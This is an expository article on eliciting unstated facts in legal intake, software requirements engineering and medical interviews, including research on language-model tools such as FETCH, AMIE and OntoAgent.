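Suppose the man whose employer dismissed him without giving a reason lives in Ohio. His employer can generally do that, but some reasons are illegal. One possible theory is that the company dismissed him for taking leave that the federal Family and Medical Leave Act protects. In simplified form, the elements for an employee of a private company lead to questions like these:

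| What he must show | What the lawyer asks | Why he might not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| The employer is large enough, with at least 50 employees within 75 miles of his workplace | "How many people work there? Does the company have other sites nearby?" | He works in a shop with nine people and forgets the warehouse across town |
| He had worked there for at least 12 months in total, and for 1,250 hours in the 12 months before the leave | "Had you worked for them before? What hours did you work?" | He counts only his latest job there, but earlier periods can count too |
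| He needed leave for a reason the Act covers, such as caring for a parent with a serious health condition | "Were you away from work at all in the past year? What for?" | He used holiday to take his mother to chemotherapy and does not think of it as medical leave |
| He gave the employer enough notice and information | "Whom did you tell, and what did you say?" | He never mentioned the Act and does not know that he didn't have to |
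| The leave was a reason for the dismissal | "What changed at work after you asked for time off?" | A supervisor complained about his absences, but he took it for bad temper |

The T-funnel is useful for asking about absences. The lawyer first asks the client to describe any time he was away, and he mentions flu and a wedding. When he runs out of examples, the lawyer asks whether he ever took time off to look after someone, and he remembers the chemotherapy. A still narrower question, "Is she your own mother or your wife's?", may sound odd to him, but he might call both women Mom, and the Act generally does not cover leave to care for a parent-in-law.

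These questions are hypothesis-driven, since each tests a possible ground for a claim. If the shop and the warehouse together employ only 30 people, the lawyer can drop this theory and move to another, such as discrimination, which has different elements and so leads to different questions.

The same method can uncover facts in a contract dispute. A sample interview from CALI involves a manufacturer whose supplier delivered computer chips late. A claim for damages requires a loss, so the lawyer asks whether the delay cost the company anything. The client says no, because the company had reserve stock. Then he remembers paying overtime to rebuild the reserves, which he had not thought of as a loss from the delay until the lawyer asked.

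### Facts to check at the start

Some facts can change the outcome of almost any case, whatever the legal theory. Asking a client about them is like a doctor routinely asking a patient about medicines.

- The place usually determines which law applies. It can turn a hopeless dismissal claim in Ohio into a good one in Germany. The Oregon State Bar tells visitors to its online referral service, before they describe a problem, that the site is not meant for people outside Oregon.
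- Dates determine whether the client still has time to act. A strong claim may be worthless the day after its deadline. CALI's *Preliminary Fact Gathering* advises lawyers to ask about place and time early, and to check how certain the client is of the answers.
- The names of the people and companies involved reveal conflicts of interest. If the firm already represents the man's employer, it generally cannot represent him against that employer, however good his claim may be.
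- Documents can contradict the client's understanding. The man may have signed an agreement to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, or accepted a severance payment in return for giving up his claims.
- Earlier proceedings may have settled the matter or changed who can pursue it. Steenhuis and Harvey (2026), in *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions*, give an example of someone who has won a judgment and wants to know how to collect the money. The missing fact is that this person is going through bankruptcy, so a bankruptcy trustee may now control the right to collect.

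Clients may not recognize the importance of a document even when they have it with them. In Smith's study, Attorney B asked his client for a copy of a letter from the other side. She handed him what she described as "something we received", which was a formal complaint with the letter attached. A complaint starts a lawsuit, and a defendant who does not respond within a few weeks can lose by default.

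The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which states base their own rules, make inquiry part of a lawyer's job. The commentary on Rule 1.1 says that competent work includes inquiry into the factual and legal elements of a problem. Since 2023, Rule 1.16 has also required lawyers to "inquire into and assess the facts and circumstances of each representation" to determine whether they may take or keep the case. The ABA added this requirement mainly because of concern about clients who use lawyers to commit crimes or fraud.

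The rules also give lawyers a reason to limit the first conversation. A lawyer who hears damaging secrets from a possible client may be unable to act for the other side later. The commentary on Rule 1.18 therefore advises lawyers to ask only for what they need to decide whether to take the matter. In practice, this means asking for names before inviting the client to tell the whole story.

### People who do not recognize a legal problem

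An interview can help only people who reach a lawyer, and many never consider contacting one. In *Accessing Justice in the Contemporary USA* (2014), the sociologist Rebecca Sandefur reported on a survey of adults in a middle-sized Midwestern city. Two-thirds had faced at least one problem in areas such as debt, housing, employment or insurance in the previous 18 months. They described only 9% of these situations as legal, and more often called them bad luck or a part of life. Among people who had sought no outside help, 46% of the reasons were that they saw no need for it, while cost was a factor in 17% of cases.

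Later surveys found the same difficulty. In the World Justice Project's poll in 101 countries, cited in *That's So FETCH* (Steenhuis, 2025), 29% of people with a legal problem recognized it as legal. In a 2017 survey by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, low-income Americans who had not sought legal help said in about a fifth of cases that one reason was not being sure the problem was legal. The surveys covered different people and problems and worded their questions differently, so the gap between 9% and 29% does not show that Americans are unusually unaware of the law.

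Some people who reach a lawyer describe their problem in a way that hides the legal issue. Steenhuis and Harvey recall a client who said that somebody was harming her with a voodoo doll. Her lawyer, who was new, kept asking questions and learned that a housemate was making violent threats. The client got a restraining order. She would have gone back to the housemate without one if the lawyer had decided from her first sentence that she had no legal problem.

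### Legal aid intake and fixed questionnaires

Legal aid organizations, which give free help to people who cannot afford a lawyer, receive more than twice as many requests as they can handle, according to the Boston Bar Association's *expanding access to justice with online tools*. Their intake interviews therefore have to establish whether an applicant qualifies as well as what the problem is. Programs funded by the Legal Services Corporation generally serve people with incomes up to 125% of the federal poverty guideline. They also consider immigration status, location and the type of case.

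Legal aid programs' rules on which cases they accept can make a seemingly minor detail decisive. Steenhuis and Westermann (2024), in *Getting in the Door*, worked with four programs in Missouri that handled housing problems. Only one specifically accepted disputes over security deposits, and two gave priority to discrimination. Subsidized housing was a common priority, so a tenant who didn't mention a subsidy might seem ineligible. Programs can change their priorities from week to week as grants start or end. Applicants may wait on hold for hours before anyone checks their eligibility.

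A guided interview can ask some of these questions online. An expert writes the questions in advance and decides which one follows each answer. A2J Author, developed by Chicago-Kent College of Law and CALI, lets lawyers build such interviews without programming. A cartoon guide leads the user towards a courthouse, and the answers go into a court form or other document. People have run these interviews millions of times, but that number does not measure how often the questions failed to elicit a decisive fact.

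Docassemble, a free program that a legal aid lawyer wrote, can choose its questions by working backwards from the result. Suppose a form must show whether the applicant qualifies for a fee waiver, and anyone who receives certain benefits or has a low income qualifies. The program's first question is about benefits. If the applicant receives them, it skips the question about income.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims and condominium disputes online, offers a tool called the Solution Explorer. Users answer questions to identify their dispute, then receive legal information and letter templates. If they cannot settle the dispute, they can go on to the right application form.

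Fixed questions work well when the rule is precise and the problem is already clear. They ensure that nobody forgets to ask about income or a court date. But the expert who writes them has to anticipate every branch, and a question such as "Were you an employee or an independent contractor?" requires users to apply the law themselves. Steenhuis and Harvey cite a usability study of a family court tool in which people struggled with legal terms and did not understand the purpose of some questions. If someone misunderstands an early question, the program may skip the questions that would have revealed the decisive fact.

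CALI warns of a similar danger when lawyers use checklists. A lawyer who works from a checklist assumes they have identified the right problem, and filling it in can become the whole purpose of the interview. CALI recommends using the list to prepare for the interview and again at the end to catch omissions.

### Language models in legal intake

Steenhuis and Westermann's Missouri tool, built with Docassemble, combined fixed rules with a language model. Ordinary code checked location and certain legal requirements, and applicants then described their problem in their own words. GPT-4-turbo compared the description with the legal aid program's written rules and either gave a view on eligibility or asked a follow-up question, up to 10 in total. When a program changed its priorities, staff could replace the text of its rules without rewriting any branching logic.

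The researchers tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on 16 invented housing problems under three programs' rules, producing 384 results. The models wrongly rejected an applicant only three times, but wrongly accepted one 49 times and asked an unnecessary question 83 times. In a separate test, a legal aid lawyer reviewed 11 transcripts in which a researcher had played a tenant who gave information bit by bit. The tool reached the right result in about eight, but in about seven it missed a follow-up question that would have improved the intake. The lawyer still gave it full marks for satisfaction, which, as with Attorney B, did not guarantee that the interview had found the important facts.

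A question from GPT-4-turbo also revealed a mistake by the researchers. A tenant with a support animal said the landlord had threatened to throw them out, and the researchers had marked the case for rejection under Western Missouri's rules. Instead of a rejection, the model returned a question about which city the tenant lived in and whether the landlord had filed for eviction. In Kansas City, the risk of eviction was enough to qualify.

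Steenhuis built a second system, FETCH, to match people with the right kind of lawyer. Users describe their problem on a web form, and if FETCH cannot categorize it with confidence, it shows them up to three questions. One person wrote only about having arthritis and difficulty walking. FETCH's questions covered benefits, the effect on work and access to buildings, and the answer to any of them could reveal a legal problem. This was one of three examples that Steenhuis examined by hand, so it does not show how often the questions help.

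Steenhuis and Harvey tested FETCH more systematically, using GPT-5 and two cheaper models. They wrote 200 short requests, each with a hidden fact meant to change the legal category. For example, someone asks how to separate from a partner after many disagreements, and the hidden fact is that the partner has cut off their access to money, which points to domestic violence. Another model judged whether the hidden fact would be a relevant answer to any of FETCH's questions. If so, FETCH received the fact and classified the request again.

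| Distinction tested, with 20 requests for each | Questions reached the hidden fact | Expected category afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Drunk-driving charge or driving licence matter | 20 | 18 |
| Tenant or landlord | 19 | 18 |
| Workplace injury or other injury | 19 | 5 |
| Criminal case or restraining order | 19 | 3 |
| Employee or employer | 18 | 11 |
| Child custody or child support | 17 | 17 |
| Debtor or creditor | 11 | 8 |
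| Bankruptcy or debt collection | 9 | 8 |
| Employment dispute or administrative hearing | 4 | 0 |
| Divorce or domestic violence | 2 | 2 |

The questions revealed the hidden fact in 138 cases (69%). FETCH then chose the expected category in 90 of those cases and missed it in 48. In many injury cases, for example, the questions revealed that the person was a contractor or off duty, but FETCH still classified the matter as workers' compensation.

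The 69% is also probably higher than FETCH would achieve with real applicants. The test supplied the hidden fact whenever it fitted a question, but a real person might not see control over money as abuse. Other researchers test how well models ask for missing legal facts. *PLawBench* (2026) scores a model's follow-up questions against a rubric. LexPilot by Zhang and colleagues and *DLawBench* by Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) have the model question a simulated client.

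Steenhuis and Harvey reworded the instructions for the cheaper models, but this did not solve the problem of choosing good questions. Although an automated judge approved 90% of the question sets, up from 83%, an experienced lawyer slightly preferred the questions from before the final revision and most of the time liked neither set. Staff at the Oregon State Bar reported that the questions were clearer and more relevant after the switch to GPT-5.

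The domestic violence result is a good reason to add fixed screening questions to an open-ended conversation. Specialists recommend asking about violence in every family law intake, but FETCH had no such rule and asked about it in only two of 20 cases. Steenhuis and Harvey suggest a dedicated set of questions for subjects like this. They acknowledge that a question about violence may seem jarring in a simple divorce and can distress someone who has experienced it, so the system would need to ask with care.

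## How requirements engineers uncover unstated assumptions

A requirements engineer rarely has a rule from which to derive questions, as a lawyer does, because the system doesn't exist yet and what it must do depends on how one particular client works. A requirement is a statement of what a system must do, such as "customers can pay by card", or how well it must do it, such as "the payment page loads within two seconds". The owner of the online shop wrote down what the site must do, but left out how many people it must serve at once.

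*Unknown knowns* (2011) lists four reasons why clients don't share what they know. Some hold it back because they see an advantage in doing so. Others don't realize its value, try to explain it and fail, or don't know that they have it. A packer who can feel from the weight of a parcel that an item is missing may find that hard to put into words. The shop owner could describe the November weekend in one sentence, but doesn't see why a developer would want to hear about it.

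Zappavigna (2007) argued in a doctoral thesis that people express tacit knowledge without noticing, in the grammar of what they say, contrary to the common assumption that they cannot articulate it. Zappavigna also piloted an interview method that targets these grammatical patterns. For example, the shop owner might mention taking on "the usual extra packers" in November. The owner is assuming that the listener knows about the rush, and a developer who asks what the packers are for will learn about it.

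### What the client and the engineer each know

In *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016) use a classification by Gervasi and colleagues that sorts relevant information by who knows it. In this classification, tacit knowledge is the "unknown known", something the client knows but the engineer does not suspect.

| Class | Client | Engineer | Example from the online shop |
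|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Knows it and has said it | Has understood it | Customers must be able to pay by card |
| Known unknown | Knows it but has not said it | Knows or suspects that the client has this information | How the shop handles returned goods |
| Unknown known | Knows it but has not said it | Does not suspect that it exists | Half of the year's orders arrive on one weekend |
| Unknown unknown | Does not know it | Does not know it | The payment company limits how many payments it accepts per minute |

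Ferrari and colleagues based their work on 34 practice interviews, in which one of them questioned people who had an idea for a new software product. One interviewee, an art historian, wanted a program to help identify who had painted a picture. He knew that many of the photographs it would need existed only on paper, but he did not mention this because he thought it was irrelevant. When the interviewer asked whether the pictures were .jpg or .tiff files, the historian asked if that was important, then explained that there was no digital archive. The interviewer had wrongly assumed that the pictures were digital, but the question was specific enough for the historian to correct the mistake.

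Ferrari and colleagues argue that moments of confusion are useful because they make the interviewer ask for an explanation. A physician in their study wanted a program to help general practitioners diagnose skin complaints, and said the aim was to reduce unnecessary visits to dermatologists. Later he gave an example that didn't fit that aim, in which a doctor prescribed the wrong drug. When the interviewer pointed this out, the physician hesitated for ten seconds, then said the main aim was to help general practitioners recognize when a condition could be severe, which he had apparently not worked out until then.

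Confusion helps only if the interviewer notices it. When a client's words can be understood in a plausible but wrong way, the interviewer accepts that meaning and moves on. Confusion also can't help if the client says nothing connected with the missing fact. The researchers conducted the interviews and judged what was revealed themselves, and they describe their paper as a vision of the problem, not a rigorous empirical study.

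### What interviews, observation, scenarios and prototypes can reach

*Requirements Elicitation* (Sutcliffe and Sawyer, 2013) compares the usual methods by the kinds of missing knowledge they can uncover. A well-planned interview can uncover what the engineer already knows to ask about, but it needs open-ended questions to uncover facts the engineer does not suspect. If the client doesn't know those facts either, the engineer also has to interview enough other people. For example, the shop owner cannot describe the payment company's limit, so the engineer has to ask somebody at the payment company.

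Observation means watching people do their work, so the engineer does not have to know what to ask, and the worker does not have to explain a routine that has become automatic. But Sutcliffe and Sawyer describe discovering tacit knowledge this way as serendipitous. A developer who visits the shop's warehouse in March might see two packers and eleven packing tables, ask about the nine spare tables, and learn about the November rush. If those tables are in storage that day, the developer may not learn about the rush.

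In a scenario, the engineer and client go step by step through a story about using the system. If the engineer asked, "It is the busiest hour of your year. What is happening?", the owner would think of the November weekend. A story about one customer ordering a lamp on a Tuesday would show how payment works, but not how many people pay at once. Sutcliffe and Sawyer therefore stress the number and diversity of scenarios.

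A prototype is a rough version of the system for the client to try. Many people find it easier to criticize a product than to describe one, and Sutcliffe and Sawyer say that prototypes make conversations more concrete and less ambiguous. But they rate prototypes as having limited potential for finding unknown knowns or unknown unknowns. One likely reason is that a prototype draws attention to what its builder put into it. The shop owner could click through one for an hour without thinking about the November rush, because a single visitor never slows it down. These ratings are the judgements of two experienced researchers who reviewed the field, not measurements of how many facts each method finds.

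### Turning "the site must be fast" into a requirement

Suppose the shop owner says the site must be fast. Nobody can test that requirement, because it doesn't specify how fast or for how many people. The developer might begin by asking how many orders the shop receives in a year. The owner truthfully answers 24,000.

To estimate how many people will use the site at once, the developer needs two quantities:

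people on the site at once = visits per hour × length of a visit in hours

Spread evenly over the year, 24,000 orders come to about 66 a day. If a tenth of them come in the busiest hour, that hour has about 6.6 orders. If one visitor in 30 buys something and a visit lasts five minutes, that means about 197 visits in that hour and 16 people on the site at once.

But half of the orders arrive on two days in November. Each of those days brings 6,000 orders, with 600 in the busiest hour. That hour has 18,000 visits, so 18,000 × 5/60 = 1,500 people are on the site at once. Even a site built for ten times the developer's estimate would be far too small. The owner answered the question correctly, but the developer could not work out the peak from an annual total.

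The developer can get the missing parts with more specific questions:

| Part of the requirement | Question | What the owner says |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | "When was the site busiest last year? Can we look at the orders for that day, hour by hour?" | The Saturday of the November sale, with 600 orders between eight and nine in the evening |
| Number of users | "What will be different this year?" | More advertising, which should bring a third more visitors |
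| Duration | "How long does the rush last?" | About four hours |
| Response time | "Try these three versions of the page. Which ones are too slow?" | Two seconds is acceptable, but four is not |
| Failure behaviour | "If more people come than the site can handle, what should happen to them?" | New visitors can wait, but anyone who is already paying must be able to finish |

A third more visitors raises the peak from 1,500 to 2,000 people. The developer can now write a requirement that a test can check:

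"With 2,000 people on the site at once for four hours, at least 95% of pages load within two seconds. If more people arrive, new visitors see a waiting page, and anyone who has started to pay can finish. No customer pays twice for the same order."

The developer specifies 95% of pages because the site could meet an average target even if a few pages were very slow. A program can simulate 2,000 visitors before November to test whether the site meets the requirement.

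The question about the busiest day reveals the decisive fact and would be a good screening question for any client with a website. Few shop owners can say how many seconds is too long, but most can tell when they are tired of waiting, so a prototype is a good way to ask about response time. The owner may never have thought about what should happen when the site is full, so the last question prompts a decision that nobody had noticed was necessary.

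### What went wrong at HealthCare.gov

The United States government opened HealthCare.gov, a website for buying health insurance, on October 1, 2013. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the US health department's watchdog, 250,000 people used the site at once that day, five times as many as officials had expected. Outages began within two hours, and only six people submitted an application and selected a plan on the first day.

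GAO's *Healthcare.gov IT Management*, a report by Congress's auditors, describes warnings about capacity in the months before the launch. Independent assessments in December 2012 and June 2013 found, among other weaknesses, that nobody had developed capacity requirements for the main system's hardware. Officials told the auditors they had wrongly estimated how many people would visit.

The most immediate bottleneck was the system through which visitors created accounts and logged in. Its contractor, QSSI, later told the HHS Office of Inspector General that it had underestimated the capacity needed because it had not known every visitor would have to use this system. QSSI believed that a planned feature, the "anonymous shopper", would let people look at insurance plans without an account. Officials postponed that feature before the launch but later confirmed that even anonymous shoppers would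 have needed an account.

QSSI had no obvious reason to ask what "anonymous" meant, since its own interpretation made sense. Ferrari and colleagues think an interviewer can't detect this kind of misunderstanding unless something else exposes it. Asking "Can anyone see a plan without logging in?" would probably have exposed this one, and the answer mattered because it determined how many people the login system had to serve.

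Missing requirements were only part of the problem. A few days before the launch, a test showed that the site could support far fewer users than planned, and the government had its contractor more than double the computing capacity. The site still failed, partly because of software errors. GAO cites an estimate that it was down 60% of the time in some weeks of October. After the government added servers and contractors fixed errors, availability rose from 42.9% to just over 93% during November. The main system's response time fell from eight seconds in late October to less than one second by December.

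### Common interviewing mistakes

*Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025) lists 14 common interviewer mistakes compiled from earlier research. Five are failures to follow up, such as accepting an unclear answer, and nine are badly worded questions, such as those that use jargon. Shen and colleagues looked for these mistakes in interviews about how people find apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. The four interviewers had at least two years of industry experience and had trained in elicitation.

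An analyst checked 30 of their questions for each mistake and judged that 21 failed to elicit tacit knowledge, 20 let an unclear statement pass, and 19 left a tacit assumption unexamined. Twenty-seven were open to more than one interpretation. Only seven used jargon, and five required technical knowledge.

Some of the criteria seem too strict. By the analyst's count, all 30 questions failed to consider alternatives, but a single question can hardly ask about alternatives, clarify an unclear word and uncover an assumption at once. The judgement is also partly subjective. The language model GPT-4o agreed with the analyst 70% of the time on whether a question had failed to elicit tacit knowledge. Since both found this fault in about two-thirds of the questions, they would have agreed about 57% of the time by chance.

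Interviewers may also stop when they have covered their prepared topics, or when new answers no longer change their understanding of the system. Either rule can lead to premature closure. A developer's list of topics may omit the busiest day of the year, and a developer who assumes that a shop has steady sales may hear ten more answers that fit that assumption.

### Language models as assistants to the interviewer

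Shen and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to write follow-up questions. When it received only the preceding conversation and a brief instruction, raters found its questions about as relevant, clear and informative as the interviewers' own. In another experiment, GPT-4o and the analyst each wrote questions designed to avoid a particular mistake. Raters recruited online thought GPT-4o had avoided the mistake better in 87 of 128 pairs.

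One analyst wrote all the human questions in that comparison, and no interviewee answered any questions. The experiment therefore shows that people liked GPT-4o's questions, but not that those questions would reveal more hidden facts. GPT-4o also wrote them from a single statement by the interviewee. That can be enough to probe what someone has said, but it is unlikely to prompt the model to raise a subject that nobody has mentioned.

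*AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux, 2026) tested a system that helps interviewers during live interviews. A language model wrote a script based on the business goals of companies with similar products. During the interview, the system marked which topics the interviewer had covered and, on request, suggested three follow-up questions. The interviewers who used it had no training in elicitation. The comparison group received an hour of instruction and two training videos, wrote their own scripts and worked without the system.

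| Average per interview | AI assistance, no training (21 interviews) | Training, no AI assistance (22 interviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Topics covered | 9.6 | 14.5 |
| Follow-up questions per topic | 3.43 | 1.15 |
| Share of scripted questions covered | 86% | 69% |
| Turns taken by the interviewer | 54.5 | 32.1 |
| Goals found per turn of the transcript | 0.98 | 1.27 |

The assisted interviewers explored fewer topics in more depth, largely because their scripts contained about half as many topics. Their interviews were also longer, and each turn yielded fewer goals for the software. Because the groups differed in both training and assistance, the study cannot separate the effects of the two. The interviewers valued the topic tracker most; 86% found it useful, while 48% found the suggested questions useful. They used only 28 of 140 suggestions word for word.

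The way Singhal and colleagues chose topics for the script could make the system worse at finding tacit knowledge. They removed any topics the interviewer was not familiar with and kept those the interviewer knew best, but a client is more likely to know something unexpected about a subject that is new to the interviewer.

*LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues, 2026) tested LENS, a program that analyses transcripts after the interviews. LENS uses a language model to extract the requirements that people stated, then combines the transcript with a description of the organization's software to suggest "latent requirements" that nobody stated. At eSentire, a cybersecurity company, team leads spent two hours a month per analyst listening to recorded calls. LENS suggested software that would transcribe the calls and check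 their quality.

LENS produced 104 latent requirements from twelve transcripts. Two experts at the company independently rated them, and on average they judged that 75% would save time, though they agreed only moderately. Their most common criticism was a lack of technical detail, and some suggestions required things that the company's tools could not do. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore treat the suggestions as starting points for further discussion with the software's intended users.

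The researchers define a latent requirement as a plausible opportunity to introduce software, which the client may never have thought of, so the 75% figure does not measure how many hidden facts LENS found. If the shop owner complained about counting stock by hand, LENS could suggest automating the count, but it could not infer from that complaint that half of the orders arrive on one weekend.

Having a model conduct the whole interview does not prevent the usual mistakes either. Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, describe an evaluation in which AI interviewers questioned simulated clients and made mistakes similar to those of human interviewers.

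Breaux and Singhal also point out that tacit knowledge is under-represented in the text used to train language models, because people are unlikely to have published needs they never stated. Models answer less accurately when their training data contains few relevant documents, so they are likely to do poorly on questions that depend on tacit knowledge, and may produce a made-up answer. This argument is based on how models perform on other rare subjects, not on a direct test of tacit knowledge.

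The shortage probably affects a model's answers more than its questions. Many published texts describe seasonal peaks in shops, so a model can easily generate a question about the busiest day. But it can't determine when this shop is busiest without the owner's answer or the sales records. If it uses a typical figure instead, it may produce a clear, complete requirement for the wrong number of visitors. The owner may well accept it because, as Breaux and Singhal note, people trust information more when it is easy to read, whether or not it is correct.

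## Which interview methods carry over to AI systems

Doctors, lawyers and requirements engineers developed their interview methods mostly for talking to people in person. An AI system usually communicates only by text, so it can use some of these methods more easily than others.

| | Doctor | Lawyer | Requirements engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the conversation opens | An open question, then time for the patient to talk | Names, to rule out a conflict of interest, then what happened and what the client wants | The client's idea or specification, then open questions about how people work now |
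| What they always ask | Medicines, allergies, past illness, family history | Place, dates, documents, earlier proceedings | No standard list, though the busiest day belongs on one for websites |
| How hypotheses generate questions | Each possible disease predicts certain symptoms | Each legal claim has elements to prove | Each scenario needs details that the client has not given |
| How they check answers | A summary, a physical examination, tests | A second pass over the timeline, documents | A prototype, observation, a test of the finished system |
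| Which records they consult | Referral letters, earlier notes, prescriptions | Contracts, letters, court papers | Order logs, existing software |
| When they stop asking | They can act safely, or the appointment ends | They have facts for or against each element | They have covered their topics, or answers no longer change the picture |

Medical, legal and engineering interviewers all start with broad questions, because a narrow first question keeps the conversation on what the interviewer already suspects. They also give the person something concrete to correct, such as a summary, a timeline or a prototype. An AI system can do both in text.

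Standard lists of questions are harder to carry over to AI systems. A doctor can ask every patient about medicines because people who visit a doctor have already decided that their problem is medical. A general-purpose assistant gets cases like the swollen lips, the dismissal and the online shop through the same text box, so it has to identify the kind of problem before it can choose a list. It could easily choose the wrong list for the legal aid client who complained of a voodoo doll.

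### What depends on the setting

A physical examination can show that a patient's account is wrong, as when someone who reports no rash has one on their back. A chatbot can't examine anyone. Photographs can partly make up for that, but they show only what the patient points the camera at. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE that asks for pictures of a rash, heart tracings or laboratory reports when the symptoms call for them.

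Doctors and lawyers have a duty of confidentiality, which gives people a reason to tell them embarrassing things. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with patients at a Boston clinic, and fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential. These patients trusted it less than actors had in earlier studies, perhaps because an actor risks nothing by confiding in a chatbot. A chatbot may get fewer honest answers than a doctor to questions about alcohol or violence, even though it can word them as well.

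Professionals who expect to speak to someone again can leave some questions for later. A family doctor can ask a patient to come back on Friday if the swelling hasn't gone down, and a lawyer can phone a client about a missing date. Many people never return to a chatbot conversation after the first reply, so the chatbot has to use that reply to ask about a decisive fact or say which fact would change its advice.

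### Who should know what is relevant

Insurance law in the United Kingdom used to require customers to know which facts mattered. Under the Marine Insurance Act 1906, which courts applied to all insurance, a customer had to volunteer anything that a "prudent insurer" would consider relevant. If the customer left out such a fact, the insurer could refuse every claim, including claims it would have paid if it had known the fact.

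In *Consumer Insurance Law* (2009), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, which advise the government on law reform, recommended ending this duty for consumers. Most consumers did not know they had the duty, and those who did usually had little idea what an insurer would find relevant. Insurers largely agreed, and only four of the 39 insurers and insurance organizations that responded to the consultation opposed reform.

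The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission describe a couple who claimed for water damage to their home. The insurer refused because the husband had not reported a conviction for common assault the month before. Nobody had asked him about convictions, but the insurer argued that the policy was a monthly contract, so the couple had to disclose new facts every month. The ombudsman ordered the insurer to deal with the claim.

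Parliament ended consumers' duty to volunteer facts to insurers with the *Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012*, which took effect in April 2013. Consumers must now take reasonable care not to misrepresent anything, which in practice means answering the insurer's questions carefully. Whether they took reasonable care depends partly on how clear and specific the questions were. If a question was clear and specific, the law presumes that the consumer knew the subject was relevant, unless the consumer shows otherwise.

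If a customer gives a wrong answer despite taking reasonable care, the insurer must pay. If the customer was careless, the insurer's remedy depends on what it would have done had it known the right answer. For example, an insurer that charged £300 but would have charged £400 can pay 75% of the claim. An insurer can refuse all claims if the customer was deliberately or recklessly misleading and the truth would have changed its decision. Australia has since adopted a similar duty, according to Lloyd's in *Duty of Disclosure* (2021), and so has New Zealand, according to the law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts in *Contracts of Insurance Act 2024*.

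The reasoning behind the Act also applies to chatbots, although the Act does not cover their advice. The party that knows which facts matter should ask about them, and asking clearly lets the other person know that the fact is relevant. The case for asking may even be stronger for a chatbot, because its users generally have less to gain by hiding a fact than someone who wants cheaper insurance.

One objection is that an insurer can write its form in advance for a single product, while a general-purpose assistant can't prepare for everything. Putting the whole burden on the adviser could also lead to very long questionnaires. The Act limits that burden by requiring care from the customer too, and it gives insurers a reason to write better questions, not just more of them. In another of the Commissions' cases, a man had answered no to a complicated question about heart problems that also mentioned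 high blood pressure. His medical notes contained some raised readings, which nobody had treated or worried about. After he had a heart attack, the insurer refused to pay, but the ombudsman found his mistake innocent. He might have answered differently if the insurer had asked separately whether anyone had ever told him his blood pressure was high.

### AMIE's five phases

AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, interviews patients by text. In the clinic version, described by Brodeur and colleagues, it continually updates a set of notes that the patient does not see. These contain a summary of the patient's story, a list of possible diagnoses, the important gaps in the information and a draft plan. The interview has five phases, which might go like this for the woman with the swollen lips:

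1. **Intake.** AMIE asks for basic details and the main complaint. She says that her lips swelled overnight and that she wants to know what she ate.
2. **History taking.** It chooses questions based on the gaps and the possible diagnoses. Food allergy is at the top of the list of diagnoses, but her regular medicines are still a gap, so it asks about them and learns of the blood pressure pill.
3. **Diagnostic validation.** It asks questions that distinguish between the remaining explanations, such as whether she had itching or hives and whether this has happened before. It then summarizes her story and invites corrections.
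4. **Assessment.** It presents possible diagnoses for her to discuss with a doctor.
5. **Wrap-up.** It answers her questions and may revise the assessment if she adds something new.

According to Saab and colleagues, an earlier version chose each question using a patient profile. The profile had fields for medicines, past illnesses, family history, travel, and symptoms the patient did or did not have, along with a ranked list of gaps. As the interview went on, the language model assessed whether there was enough information to move to the next phase. If there was not, it generated a question about a gap or about the uncertainty between diagnoses.

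The profile can distinguish "takes no medicines" from "has not said whether she takes medicines", much as a doctor's notes record pertinent negatives. Its fixed headings also give some protection against premature closure, because an empty medicines heading remains a gap even when the model rates a food allergy as almost certain. But the model also ranks the gaps by importance, and it can rank the decisive one too low.

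Saab and colleagues tested the structure by comparing AMIE with the same language model without the phases and gap-based questioning. Both interviewed simulated patients. In cases based on clinical documents, the correct diagnosis was ranked first 98% of the time with the structure and 89% without it. In cases based on heart tracings, it was ranked first 28% of the time with the structure and 20% without it. Scores for gathering information improved less, from 4.00 to 4.17 out of 5 in the document cases. A language model did the scoring. The test removed the whole structure at once, so it doesn't show how much the list of gaps alone helped.

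Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, went further with a version that takes the patient's history but may not give a diagnosis or treatment advice. A second program checks each message for such advice, and a physician reviews the case before the patient receives any. The interview ends when the model has enough information or reaches a limit on the number of turns. The ban on advice during the interview also prevents the system from giving the patient an answer after asking only one question.

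### OntoAgent's tree of questions

OntoAgent, described in *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), takes its topics from earlier projects rather than relying on the model to list every gap. It interviews people who want a website, using an "experience ontology", a tree with three levels. Experts chose the broad aspects at the top level: interaction, content and style. The second level contains dimensions such as search or login, and the third contains specific details to ask about, such as how to sort search results. A language model builds the lower levels from descriptions of other websites, merging similar topics to keep the tree from growing too large.

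Before the interview, OntoAgent scores the branches by how well they match the client's request. It reorders the remaining questions after each answer and drops those that no longer apply. For example, if the client doesn't want user accounts, it skips questions about logging in. If several questions on one aspect produce no new requirement, it asks whether the client has any other requirements of that kind, and closes the whole branch if the client says no. The interview ends when no questions remain or it reaches the maximum number of turns.

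Jin and colleagues tested OntoAgent on 101 simulated clients with hidden requirements. It found 69% of the requirements, while the best of five other methods found 52%. GPT-5.1, the language model OntoAgent used, found 13% with a simple prompt and 41% once it had the tree. Choosing, reordering and dropping questions accounted for the rest of the gain.

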